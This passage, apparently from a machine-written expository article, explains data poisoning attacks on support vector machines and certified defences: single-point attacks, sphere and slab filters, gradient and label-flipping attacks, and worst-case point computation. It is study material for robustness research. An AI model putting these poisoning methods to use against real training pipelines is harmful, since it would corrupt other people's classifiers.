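# Hinge-loss support vector machines and the minimax analysis of training-set corruption

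## Support vector machines, the hinge loss and corrupted training data

A support vector machine (SVM) uses labelled examples to learn a rule that sorts new items into two classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave the method the form that most software still uses. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data that are chosen to make the learned rule perform badly. Any system that learns from data supplied by strangers is exposed to this attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists several real cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users.

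Spam filtering is a convenient running example because a spam filter's training data come from outside by design. The Enron corpus, a standard test bed, has 4,137 training emails, 30% of them spam, and just over 5,100 distinct words. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an SVM trained on the clean emails misclassifies 2.9% of the test emails.

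### Linear classifiers and margins

A vector x represents an email, with each coordinate counting the occurrences of one word. A linear classifier has a vector θ with one weight per word. It labels the email spam (+1) if the weighted sum ⟨θ,x⟩ is positive and legitimate (−1) if the sum is negative. For example, if "winner" has weight 0.8 and "meeting" has weight −0.5, an email with "winner" twice and "meeting" once scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the classifier labels it spam.

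The margin of a labelled email (x, y) is the number y⟨θ,x⟩. The email above has a margin of 1.1 if it is spam. If it is legitimate, its margin is −1.1 and the classifier is wrong by a fair amount. Many SVMs also add a constant offset to the score, but most of the analysis below omits it.

Cortes and Vapnik use "margin" for the geometric width of the empty band between the two classes. The two senses are closely related. A point lies at distance |⟨θ,x⟩|/‖θ‖ from the boundary where the score is zero, so if every training point has y⟨θ,x⟩ ≥ 1, every point is at least 1/‖θ‖ away from it. Shrinking ‖θ‖ while keeping every y⟨θ,x⟩ at 1 or more therefore widens the band. This is the original idea of the SVM and the reason the training objective includes the length of θ.

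### The hinge loss

What the owner of a spam filter cares about is the 0/1 error: one for each mistake, zero otherwise. Training on it directly is hard. Cortes and Vapnik note that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They minimise the total size of the violations instead, and this leads to the hinge loss:

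ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩)

The hinge loss falls linearly with slope −1 as the margin increases, reaches zero at margin 1, and stays at zero for larger margins.

| Margin | 0/1 error | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −9 | 1 | 10 |

The hinge loss on an example is never less than the classification error. If the margin is zero or negative, the hinge loss is at least 1 and the error is at most 1. If the margin is positive, the error is 0 and the hinge loss cannot be negative. Certificates against poisoning rely on this inequality, which still holds when both quantities are averaged over a dataset. For example, an average hinge loss of 0.07 guarantees an error rate of at most 7% on the same data.

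The bound can be loose, as the last row shows, and other convex curves also lie above the 0/1 error. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) plot several of them in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, including the exponential loss used in boosting and the logistic loss. There is some reason to prefer the hinge loss. According to *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012), if some linear classifier of fixed length has margins below γ on only a share ν of the data, minimising the expected hinge loss gives an error rate of at most ν(1 + 1/γ), and no convex loss can guarantee less than half of that. With ν = 1% and γ = 0.1, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 11%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 5.5%.

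### Convexity and subgradients

A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never lies below the graph: f(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1−t) f(v) for every t between 0 and 1. For a fixed email, the hinge loss is the larger of two functions of θ, the constant 0 and the linear function 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩. The larger of two linear functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The total hinge loss over a training set is therefore convex, so any local minimum is a global one.

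The kink at margin 1 leaves the hinge without a derivative there. A subgradient fills the gap. It is any vector g for which f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ at every θ′, in other words the slope of a line or plane that touches the graph at θ and never rises above it. For the hinge loss:

- if the margin is below 1, the subgradient is −yx;
- if the margin is above 1, it is 0;
- if the margin is exactly 1, every −s·yx with s between 0 and 1 qualifies.

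A training step moves θ against the subgradient, so an email with margin below 1 pushes θ in the direction yx. The strength of the push is ‖x‖, the length of the email's vector, whether the margin is 0.9 or −900.

### The training objective

An SVM minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of θ:

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨θ,xᵢ⟩)

This is regularisation, a brake on complicated or extreme solutions, and λ sets its strength. At the minimum, zero must be a subgradient of the whole expression, which gives

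λθ = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 for points with margin below 1, 0 for points with margin above 1, and something in between for points exactly at 1. The trained classifier is thus a weighted sum of the points with margin at most 1. These are the support vectors. The other emails add nothing to the sum, and deleting one of them would leave θ unchanged as long as the factor 1/n in the objective kept its old value.

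Taking the inner product of both sides with θ turns the left side into λ‖θ‖² and the right side into the average of sᵢ times the margin. No term in that average exceeds 1, so ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/√λ, whatever the data. Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues obtain the same bound by a duality argument in *Pegasos*. For the Enron filter, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.09 by validation, which caps ‖θ‖ at 3.33. Some analyses replace the penalty with a fixed cap, ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ. Both limits hold for poisoned data as well as clean data, but regularisation does not keep an attacker in check.

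### What a single point can do

Take 100 clean emails described by one score x: 50 spam emails at x = 1 and 50 honest ones at x = −1. Every email has margin θ, so θ = 1 brings the hinge loss to zero. Now the attacker adds one point at x = −R and labels it spam. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the total loss is

100·max(0, 1−θ) + max(0, 1+Rθ)

With R = 50, the minimum stays at θ = 1, where the total loss is 51, all from the added point. With R = 101, the loss at θ = 1 is 102, while the loss at θ = −1/101 is only about 100.99. Training therefore produces a negative weight, and the filter misclassifies all 100 clean emails. The penalty has zero slope at θ = 0, so after it is restored, the sign of the best θ still depends only on whether R is greater than 100, for every value of λ.

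The same thing works in any number of dimensions and for any clean dataset. Let G be the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the clean points, N the number of points including the added one, and u whatever direction the attacker would like θ to have. Choose a small positive number c and add a single point with

yx = λNcu − G

If c is small enough, the clean margins at θ = cu are all below 1, and so is the new point's margin, λNc² − c⟨u,G⟩. Every sᵢ is then 1, and the optimality condition becomes λNcu = G + (λNcu − G), which holds, so the learner returns exactly cu. Predictions depend only on the direction of cu, which the attacker chose, and not on its small length.

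*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) had studied the case with no clean data, in which a teacher writes the entire training set. The teacher can teach an SVM any decision boundary with one item if the SVM has no offset, and with two if it has one. Clean data only add the term −G, which the attacker's point has to cancel. Teaching exact weights takes more items than teaching a boundary. The number is λ‖θ‖², rounded up, when the objective sums the losses instead of averaging them. The lower bound on this number comes from the inner-product step used above.

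*Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) gives a worst-case result for an attacker who replaces points instead of adding them. For any linear classifier trained on a convex loss, there are datasets on which altering one vector makes it misclassify an entire class. In the paper's experiment on heart-rhythm records, 37 positive and 49 negative, moving one record far away drove an unregularised SVM to 100% error on one of the classes. A classifier trained on the 0/1 error was more robust, with a worst class error of 2.7%, or one record in 37. Training it required solving a mixed-integer program, which took so much computation that the experiment used only a fifth of the training data.

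Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, attribute the fragility to the hinge loss having no upper limit. Any convex replacement has the same problem, because a convex function that decreases anywhere must rise without limit in the opposite direction. The ramp loss, min(1, hinge), caps the hinge loss at 1. In the example with 100 emails, the attacker's point would have a loss of at most 1 however large R is, and the learner would keep θ = 1. But the ramp loss is not convex, so a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be a global one.

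### Filtering first: the sphere and the slab

The single-point attack requires adding a vector about as long as G, a sum over the whole clean dataset. For a spam filter, that can mean an "email" thousands of times longer than a normal one. A learner can remove the attack and keep the convex loss by discarding such outliers before training, which security researchers call data sanitisation.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the filter by its feasible set F, the set of labelled points that survive it. Their two main examples use the class means μ₊ and μ₋, the average spam email and the average honest one. For a point with label y, μ_y is the mean of its own class and μ₋y the mean of the other:

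- sphere filter: keep (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y;
- slab filter: keep (x, y) if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The sphere limits a point's distance from its class mean in every direction, while the slab limits only its displacement along the line joining the two means. Suppose the +1 and −1 classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 8. A point at (2, 10) labelled +1 passes the slab because its displacement is perpendicular to that line, but it fails the sphere because it is 10 from its mean. A point at (−0.5, 0) with the same label passes the sphere because it is only 2.5 from its mean, but it fails the slab because 2.5 times the gap of 4 between the means is 10, which exceeds s. A learner can apply both filters together.

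The thresholds come from the data, and strict ones discard honest emails. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that discard 30% of the data, while Koh and colleagues discard 5% of each class. F also excludes impossible inputs. A word count must be a non-negative whole number, so F excludes an email with −3 occurrences of "meeting".

A filter's resistance to attack depends heavily on where the class means come from. The attacker cannot influence a fixed filter, such as a list of permitted words or an idealised "oracle" filter that uses the true class means. Nobody has the true means in practice, but if even the oracle fails, a real filter is likely to fail too. A data-dependent filter estimates the means from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the attacker can also target the filter itself.

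The sphere limits the norm of any added point to at most ‖μ_y‖ + r_y. This limits how far a single point can push θ, so the attacker needs many points to move it far.

### The order of play

Steinhardt and colleagues model the attack as a game with a fixed order of moves. First, n clean points are drawn from the true distribution of emails. The attacker then looks at those points and adds εn more, choosing both their contents and their labels. Last, the learner applies the filter and trains on the points that fall in F. The attacker can add points but cannot alter existing ones. This suits systems that constantly collect reviews, reports or mail, where an attacker may need only a user account to add data but would have to break in to change stored data.

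The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training algorithm, and in the version of Koh and colleagues the test set too. No real spammer knows all this, but the assumption follows an old rule of cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should not depend on its design staying secret, because a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. Cinà and colleagues concede that full knowledge is not always realistic but value the assumption for worst-case analysis, since a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands those who know less.

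In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise a mail filter's error rate on all incoming messages until the filter is useless, a kind of denial of service. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the model's output on particular inputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's training data so that the model approves one application.

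An indiscriminate attacker tries to maximise the test error of the learner's classifier. This is a nested, or bilevel, problem because the learner finds that classifier by solving its own minimisation problem. The minimax approach of 2017 replaces the test error with the training loss on the combined clean and poisoned data.

The literature measures the attacker's budget in two ways. The poisoning fraction ε is the ratio of added points to clean ones, so at ε = 0.03 the attacker adds 124 emails to Enron's 4,137. The malicious noise rate η is the adversary's share of the whole sample, so η = ε/(1+ε), and ε = 0.3 corresponds to η ≈ 0.23. Learning theorists mostly use η and ask how large it can be while the learner still reaches a target error rate α. A classic result of Kearns and Li shows that no algorithm can do this unless η is below α/(1+α). *Resilient Linear Classification* works out this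 limit for a target error of 10%, where the adversary can control no more than about 9.1% of the sample.

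## Attacks on support vector machines as a two-level problem, 2011 to 2015

An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier chooses the poisoned data but not the parameters. The learner chooses those, by training. With D_c for the clean data and D_p for the poisoned data, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L_test(θ̂) over all sets D_p of εn points from F,

where θ̂ minimises the SVM training objective on D_c and D_p together.

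L_test is the average hinge loss on test data. The attacker uses it in place of the error rate, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for a search. The two lines form a bilevel problem, and the attacker has to solve the second line again for every candidate D_p.

### Why convex training does not make the attack convex

Training is convex in θ as long as the data stay put. The attacker moves the data, and θ̂ responds in a complicated way. The earlier example with 100 emails, to which the attacker adds one point at x = −R labelled spam, shows how. With λ = 0.1, training gives these results on test emails that look like the clean ones:

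| R | Trained θ | Test hinge loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 95 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0% |
| 100.1 | −0.010 | 1.010 | 100% |
| 200 | −0.005 | 1.005 | 100% |

The test loss is exactly zero up to R = 89.9, rises steeply until R is just over 100, and then falls slowly towards 1. A concave function, which is a convex one turned upside down, is easy to maximise because any local maximum is also the global maximum. The test loss is not concave, because a concave function cannot stay flat and then rise. An attacker who starts at R = 50 and follows the slope makes no progress because the slope there is zero, even though the attack would succeed completely at some larger values of R.

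Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) note in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* that two-level problems are in general strongly NP-hard, and usually non-convex even when the inner problem is convex. The attacks of 2011 to 2015 therefore search for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

### The gradient attack of 2012

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, optimise the position of one added point at a time while keeping its label fixed. Their attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and draws a separate validation set from the same source to measure the damage.

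The attack starts from a clean point of one class with its label flipped. Almost any such point will do, provided it lies deep enough on the wrong side. The next step is to work out how the trained θ̂ would respond if the added point x_c moved by a small amount dx. Retraining for every possible direction would be far too slow, but the optimality condition from the previous section gives the answer directly:

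λNθ = Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ

N counts all the training points, and the values of s (0, 1 or in between) divide them into three groups. Suppose the move is so small that no point changes group. Then only the points at margin 1, a set S, can adjust their s. The added point, being mislabelled, normally has s = 1. Differentiating the condition gives

λN dθ = y_c dx + Σ yᵢxᵢ dsᵢ, with the sum over S.

The points in S must also stay at margin 1, so ⟨dθ, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for each of them. The two requirements together leave a single possibility:

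dθ = (y_c / λN) P dx

Here P is the projection that removes the component of dx in the span of the points in S, so the classifier can turn only in directions orthogonal to the points at margin 1. The example has a flat stretch because at θ = 1 all 100 clean emails are at margin 1 and span the only dimension, so P is zero.

Let V be the sum of yx over the validation points with margin below 1. The total validation loss changes by −⟨V, dθ⟩, so by the chain rule it rises fastest when x_c moves in the direction −y_c PV. The attacker thus uses the added point to oppose V, much as the single-point attack of the previous section cancelled the sum G. Biggio and colleagues also include an offset, which adds one equation to the linear system but does not change the idea.

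The attack then takes a short step of fixed length, retrains, and repeats until the validation loss stops growing. Retraining takes little computation because an incremental method updates the previous solution. The steps must be short because a long one would move points between groups and invalidate the derivative. The search can also halt early if the added point starts too close to the class whose label it carries. The point's margin can then end up above 1, in which case its s is zero and it has no influence on θ̂.

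The method extends to kernel SVMs, which replace each inner product ⟨x,x′⟩ with a function K(x,x′) and can therefore draw curved boundaries. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(γ/2)‖x−x′‖²), which is near 1 for neighbouring points and near 0 for distant ones. The attack point enters the gradient only through the derivatives of K, and for the RBF kernel the derivative with respect to x_c is γK(xᵢ,x_c)(xᵢ − x_c). The 2012 attack produces an input that an attacker can submit, unlike earlier attacks on kernel methods, which built their points in the transformed space where the kernel SVM is linear.

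### What one added digit did

Biggio and colleagues first tried the method on two Gaussian clouds in the plane, with 25 training points per class. With a linear kernel, the added point moved outward until it reached a corner of the box drawn around the data. With an RBF kernel, it stopped inside the box, at a peak of the validation loss that was also the peak of the classification error.

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The tasks were to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each run trained a linear SVM on 100 random images, gave the attacker 500 more for validation, and measured the error on the MNIST test images. In the runs shown in the paper, a single added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from a mislabelled digit, which did much less harm before it was optimised.

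During the optimisation, an image of a 7 labelled 1 gradually straightened at the bottom until it resembled a 1, and a 9 labelled 8 grew a rounder lower half. The search capped the size of the added point, which ruled out the enormous outliers of the single-point construction. When the attacker added more images one at a time, the average error rose steadily with their share of the training set.

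The result is striking for a poisoning fraction of only 0.01, or one image in 100, but 100 images is a tiny training set for 784 pixels, and the paper attributes its high variance between runs to the small samples. The regularisation strength λ also stayed fixed during the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this overstates the danger, because a learner who tunes λ on a small trusted dataset will choose a larger value when the training set is poisoned. In their experiments, λ did increase with the strength of the attack and the stronger penalty prevented some of the damage, though this defence requires some data that the attacker cannot alter.

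Biggio and colleagues name two further obstacles. The attacker must control the label of the added point, but many spam filters take their labels from users. The attacker must also turn an optimised vector back into a real object, which is easy for pixels but much harder for an email.

### Flipping labels under a budget

Some attackers control only the labels. For example, a paid annotator or a user who clicks "report spam" can mislabel emails but cannot rewrite them. Such an attacker chooses at most L training points and reverses their labels. This changes existing data, so it falls outside the game in which the attacker only adds points, but the two-level structure is the same.

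Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made the first attempt to attack SVMs by flipping training labels. Their heuristic generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the most damaging one. It favours points that the classifier trained on clean data gets right by a wide margin, and it coordinates the flips along a random direction so that the boundary rotates. The paper also proposes a defence that corrects the kernel matrix to allow for wrong labels.

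Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote down the bilevel problem and tried to solve it by brute force. Choosing 20 of 300 labels allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their practical method, ALFA, changes the objective to finding a relabelled training set on which the original classifier has a high loss and the newly trained one has a low loss. A classifier that fits such a set well is presumably very different from the original.

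The algorithm lists every training point twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two easy problems:

- with the weights held fixed, train an SVM on the weighted copies;
- with the SVM held fixed, shift weight to the flipped copies that lower the objective most, up to the budget.

Each step lowers the objective, and the process settles after 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 points. ALFA then flips the labels with the largest weights.

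On a two-dimensional toy problem with a curved boundary, 20 flips out of 100 raised the test error of an RBF SVM from 5.1% to 40.8%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Xiao and colleagues also ran ALFA against the correction proposed in 2011. The corrected SVM withstood random label noise but still suffered badly under the attack. On ten real datasets they measured what percentage of labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier did no better than a coin. "Furthest first" is a crude rule that flips the points lying furthest from the boundary. Three of the ten datasets, with 200 training points each, give the flavour:

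| Dataset | Kernel | Random flips | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | linear | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| acoustic | RBF | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| letter | linear | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| letter | RBF | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| dna | linear | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| dna | RBF | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets with the RBF kernel, but with the linear kernel it needed fewer than every other method on only four. On four others the furthest-first rule needed fewer flips than ALFA, and on dna even random flipping did.

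*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) compared ALFA with three other searches. One lets the labels take fractional values and uses gradient ascent, with the same differentiated optimality conditions as the 2012 attack. Another is a revision of the 2011 heuristic, designed to tilt the boundary as far as possible. The third, correlated clusters, grows sets of flips greedily, retraining to test each change. On five real datasets with 500 training points each, correlated clusters was the most damaging attack overall and by far the slowest, and it drove the error of RBF SVMs to almost 50% on two datasets. ALFA and the tilting attack matched it on two other datasets with much less computation.

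In both papers, the RBF kernel often made the SVM more vulnerable to label flips. Theorists had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit the influence of a point with extreme features, but an attacker who only flips labels does not need extreme features, and a flexible boundary is easier to bend.

### Machine teaching as an attack

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines that field as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a model one would like it to learn. The setting was education, but nothing in the definition requires the teacher to mean well. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turn the teacher into an attacker who starts from someone else's data and wants to alter it as little as possible. For an SVM, the attacker minimises

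½‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + (c/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where θ* is the classifier the attacker wants, X₀ holds the original features, X the altered ones, and c sets the price of tampering. The goal need not be a high error rate. It can be any θ* that suits the attacker.

The method replaces the inner training problem with its optimality conditions and differentiates them to find how θ̂ depends on the data. It works for any learner with a smooth enough convex objective, and the paper also applies it to logistic and linear regression. For the SVM, the paper's derivative holds each point's s constant while the point moves, so it omits the adjustment by the points at margin 1 that Biggio and colleagues compute. In the example with 100 emails, the derivative would give a slope at R = 50 where there is none.

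The SVM experiment used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a label for good or poor quality. The fictitious attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that matters. The attack reached the target classifier with an effort of 370, measured by the second term of the objective, against 515 for a simpler method that moves each wine just far enough to satisfy the target. An effort of 370 is still heavy tampering, since with c = 0.1 it means that the typical wine moved about two standard deviations. The changes fell mostly on alcohol, and Mei and Zhu suggest that an analyst who knew where to look might notice them.

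The best attack depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. In a second experiment, the attacker tried to hide the warming trend shown by a straight line fitted to a century of ice records from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The best attack changed every year slightly when effort was the sum of squared changes, but changed one year by a lot when effort was the sum of absolute changes.

Mei and Zhu's SVM attack is not a convex problem. Their paper states that it is, in contrast to the greedy search of 2012, but Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that Mei and Zhu later told them the claim was incorrect. The example with 100 emails, which has no offset, shows why. When the target is θ* = −1, the first term of the objective stays at 2 until R reaches 89.9, then suddenly starts to fall at about 0.2 per unit of R. The slope of a convex function never decreases, and the second term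 is too smooth to cancel this sudden drop in slope. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to find the best possible attack. The figure of 370 is the effort of one attack that works, and another may need less.

### A lower bound on the harm

All these methods search locally or use heuristics, so the error they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. For example, if the most damaging poisoned set a search finds produces 6% error, the worst case is at least 6% but could be 60%.

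Stalling is also a problem in practice. On several datasets, a one-line rule found better attacks than ALFA did. Steinhardt and colleagues ran a gradient attack of the 2012 type against an SVM protected by sphere and slab filters. It did clearly less damage than their own attack, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. The kinks in the hinge also cause difficulty, because the derivative is valid only while every point stays in its group. A later attack smooths the hinge for this reason.

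In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) recommend that designers simulate attacks before deployment. This is sound advice, since simulations can expose a weak defence, but they cannot prove that a defence is secure. As Steinhardt and colleagues object, there may always be a cleverer attack that nobody tried. Proving security requires an upper bound on the damage from any set of points the attacker could add. Solving the bilevel problem exactly would supply that bound, but this became feasible only later and in restricted cases.

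## Why the worst point for the hinge loss solves a linear problem

The bilevel problem is hard because the classifier changes whenever the attacker moves a point. If θ is fixed, the attacker only has to find the feasible point on which that classifier has the largest hinge loss. The minimax approach of 2017 solves this smaller problem many times, for one θ after another, so it matters that each solution takes little computation. For the sphere filter, the solution is a one-line formula.

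### From the largest loss to the smallest margin

With θ fixed, the attacker wants to maximise the hinge loss over x, and the loss is convex in x. Convex functions are easy to minimise but in general hard to maximise, because they can have a separate local maximum at every corner of the feasible set, and a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners.

The hinge loss avoids this difficulty because it depends on x only through the margin, and it never rises as the margin grows. If one point has a smaller margin than another, its loss is at least as large. A feasible point with the smallest margin therefore has the largest loss:

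max over F of max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩) = max(0, 1 − m), where m is the smallest value of y⟨θ,x⟩ over F.

The label has only two possible values, so the attacker can try both. For each label y, the attacker minimises y⟨θ,x⟩ over the inputs that the filter accepts with that label, then keeps whichever of the two points has the larger loss. With θ and y fixed, y⟨θ,x⟩ is linear in x. On a convex set, every local minimum of a linear function is a global minimum, so a search that can no longer improve its point has found the best one.

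For the sphere and slab together, Steinhardt and colleagues write the problem for each label as

minimise y⟨θ,x⟩ subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The problem has a linear objective but is called a quadratic program because the sphere constraint contains a squared distance. Standard optimisation software solves it.

If the filter is fixed, it allows the same choices for every added point. Since the total loss is also a sum over points, the worst set of εn points for a given θ is the worst single point repeated εn times. This shortcut fails for a data-dependent filter, because the added points jointly shift the class means and so change which points pass.

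If every feasible point has a margin of 1 or more, every feasible loss is zero, so the largest loss is not unique to the point with the smallest margin. Suppose the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), both classes have radius 1, and θ = (1, 0). Every point that passes the sphere filter then has a margin between 1 and 3, so any added point has zero hinge loss under this classifier. Minimising the margin still gives a correct answer, since zero is the largest loss available. It is also more practical than maximising the loss directly, because the loss is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1 and a search that starts there has no slope to follow, whereas the margin has the same slope everywhere.

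### Linear in x, linear in θ, but not in both

The margin y⟨θ,x⟩ is linear in x when θ is fixed and linear in θ when x is fixed, but it is not linear in both jointly. In one dimension with y = 1, the margin is θx. It is 1 at (θ, x) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0 at their midpoint, so it is not concave. It is −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 0 at their midpoint, so it is not convex.

Training is tractable because the classifier's score is linear in θ, which makes the hinge loss convex in θ. The score is also linear in x, so the attacker can find the worst point for a fixed classifier by solving a linear problem. This reduction doesn't make the bilevel problem, in which θ̂ changes with x, any easier.

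Recent work on logistic regression illustrates how hard that is. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) consider an attacker who adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and wants the highest possible loss on the clean data after training. They replace the training step with its optimality condition and transform the problem until the only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns. On eight datasets, a global solver found much stronger upper bounds with this reformulation than with the original formulation within the same time limit, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. These difficulties do not arise when θ is fixed, because there is no training step to represent.

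### The worst point in a sphere

With the sphere filter alone, the attacker can solve the problem by hand. Write the added point as x = μ_y + v, where v is its displacement from the class mean and ‖v‖ ≤ r_y. The margin splits into two parts:

y⟨θ,x⟩ = y⟨θ,μ_y⟩ + y⟨θ,v⟩

The first part does not depend on the attacker's choice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part is at least −‖θ‖‖v‖, and so at least −r_y‖θ‖. It reaches that value when v has the full length r_y and points in the direction of −yθ. The worst point is therefore

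x* = μ_y − y r_y θ/‖θ‖

and its loss is

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

The attacker starts at the class mean and moves straight towards the wrong side of the boundary, as far as possible without being rejected by the filter. If θ = 0, the formula for x* does not apply, but every point then has loss 1, so the attacker can choose any point the filter accepts.

For a numerical case, keep the means μ₊ = (2, 0) and μ₋ = (−2, 0), and let θ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and r = 3. For the label +1,

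x* = (2, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −2.4).

For the label +1, the worst point has margin 0.12 − 1.92 = −1.8, so its loss is 2.8. The formula gives the same loss, 1 − 1.2 + 3 = 2.8. For the label −1, the worst point is (−0.2, 2.4), and its loss is also 2.8 because the example is symmetric. If the filter allowed a radius of 4 for the negative class, the largest loss for that class would be 3.8, and the attacker would choose the label −1.

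Other filter shapes also have closed-form worst points. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, list the minimisers of a linear function over several standard sets, centred at the origin. Shifted to the class mean (2, 0), three of them give these results for the label +1 and θ = (0.6, 0.8):

| What the filter limits to 3 | Worst point | Loss | Term added to the loss |
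|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute deviations | (2, −3) | 2.2 | 3 × largest absolute weight |
| Euclidean distance (the sphere) | (0.2, −2.4) | 2.8 | 3 × length of θ |
| Each deviation separately (a box) | (−1, −3) | 4.0 | 3 × sum of absolute weights |

The losses grow down the table because each set contains the one above it. The shape of the filter also affects which words the attacker changes in a poisoned email. If the filter limits the sum of the deviations, the attacker changes only the word with the largest weight, by as much as the filter allows. If it limits each word separately, the attacker changes every word with a nonzero weight. In all three cases, computation grows in proportion to the number of words.

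If the filter has a less convenient shape, there may be no formula for the worst point. A program that finds the nearest feasible point to any given point is then enough. Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, shows that for any closed, bounded and convex set, one such projection yields a nearly exact minimiser of a linear function. The method multiplies the vector of coefficients by a large negative number and projects the result onto the set. In the example, projecting −100θ onto the sphere gives about (0.16, −2.37), with a margin of −1.7996, compared with the true minimum of −1.8.

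### The norm term as a penalty

The term r_y‖θ‖ in the worst-case loss acts as a regulariser when the learner minimises that loss. Unlike the usual SVM penalty, it uses the length of θ rather than its square, and its strength comes from the filter's radius rather than from a parameter the learner tunes.

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves a related result for an adversary who shifts the existing training points. If the lengths of the shifts total at most c, and no linear classifier separates the data perfectly, then training against the worst possible shifts is the same as minimising the total hinge loss plus a penalty of c‖θ‖. If the adversary measures shifts in a different norm, the penalty changes as in the last column of the table above. The separation assumption guarantees that some point is misclassified, so the adversary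 can raise the loss by c‖θ‖ by shifting that point alone. The sphere formula has a similar condition, because r_y‖θ‖ counts in full only when the worst margin is below 1.

Whether a longer θ helps or hurts the learner depends on where the sphere lies. Write θ = tu, with u a direction of length 1. The worst loss is then

max(0, 1 + t(r_y − y⟨u,μ_y⟩)).

The number y⟨u,μ_y⟩ is the distance of the class mean from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. In the example, that distance is 1.2 and the radius is 3, so the sphere extends 1.8 beyond the boundary and the worst loss is 1 + 1.8t, which grows with the length of θ. If the whole sphere lay on the correct side, a longer θ would lower the worst loss and eventually bring it to zero. A longer θ usually lowers the loss on the clean data, since it brings correctly classified points up to margin 1. When the sphere crosses the boundary,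 the learner therefore has to balance a lower loss on the clean data against a higher worst loss.

### Adding the slab

In the example, the line between the class means runs along the first axis and has length 4. For the label +1 with s = 4, the slab rule is |4(x₁ − 2)| ≤ 4, so x₁ must lie between 1 and 3. This excludes (0.2, −2.4), the worst point under the sphere alone. The attacker's best choice is now x₁ = 1, where the sphere allows the second coordinate to go down to −√(9 − 1), or about −2.83. The new worst point, (1, −2.83), has a margin of about −1.66 and a loss of about 2.66. The slab reduces the horizontal movement by 0.8 but the loss by only 0.14, because a point that moves less sideways can move further down without leaving the sphere.

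The general solution is just as simple, however many features the data have. Split the displacement v into three perpendicular parts:

- a, its component along the line between the means;
- b, its component along whatever part of yθ is perpendicular to that line;
- w, everything else.

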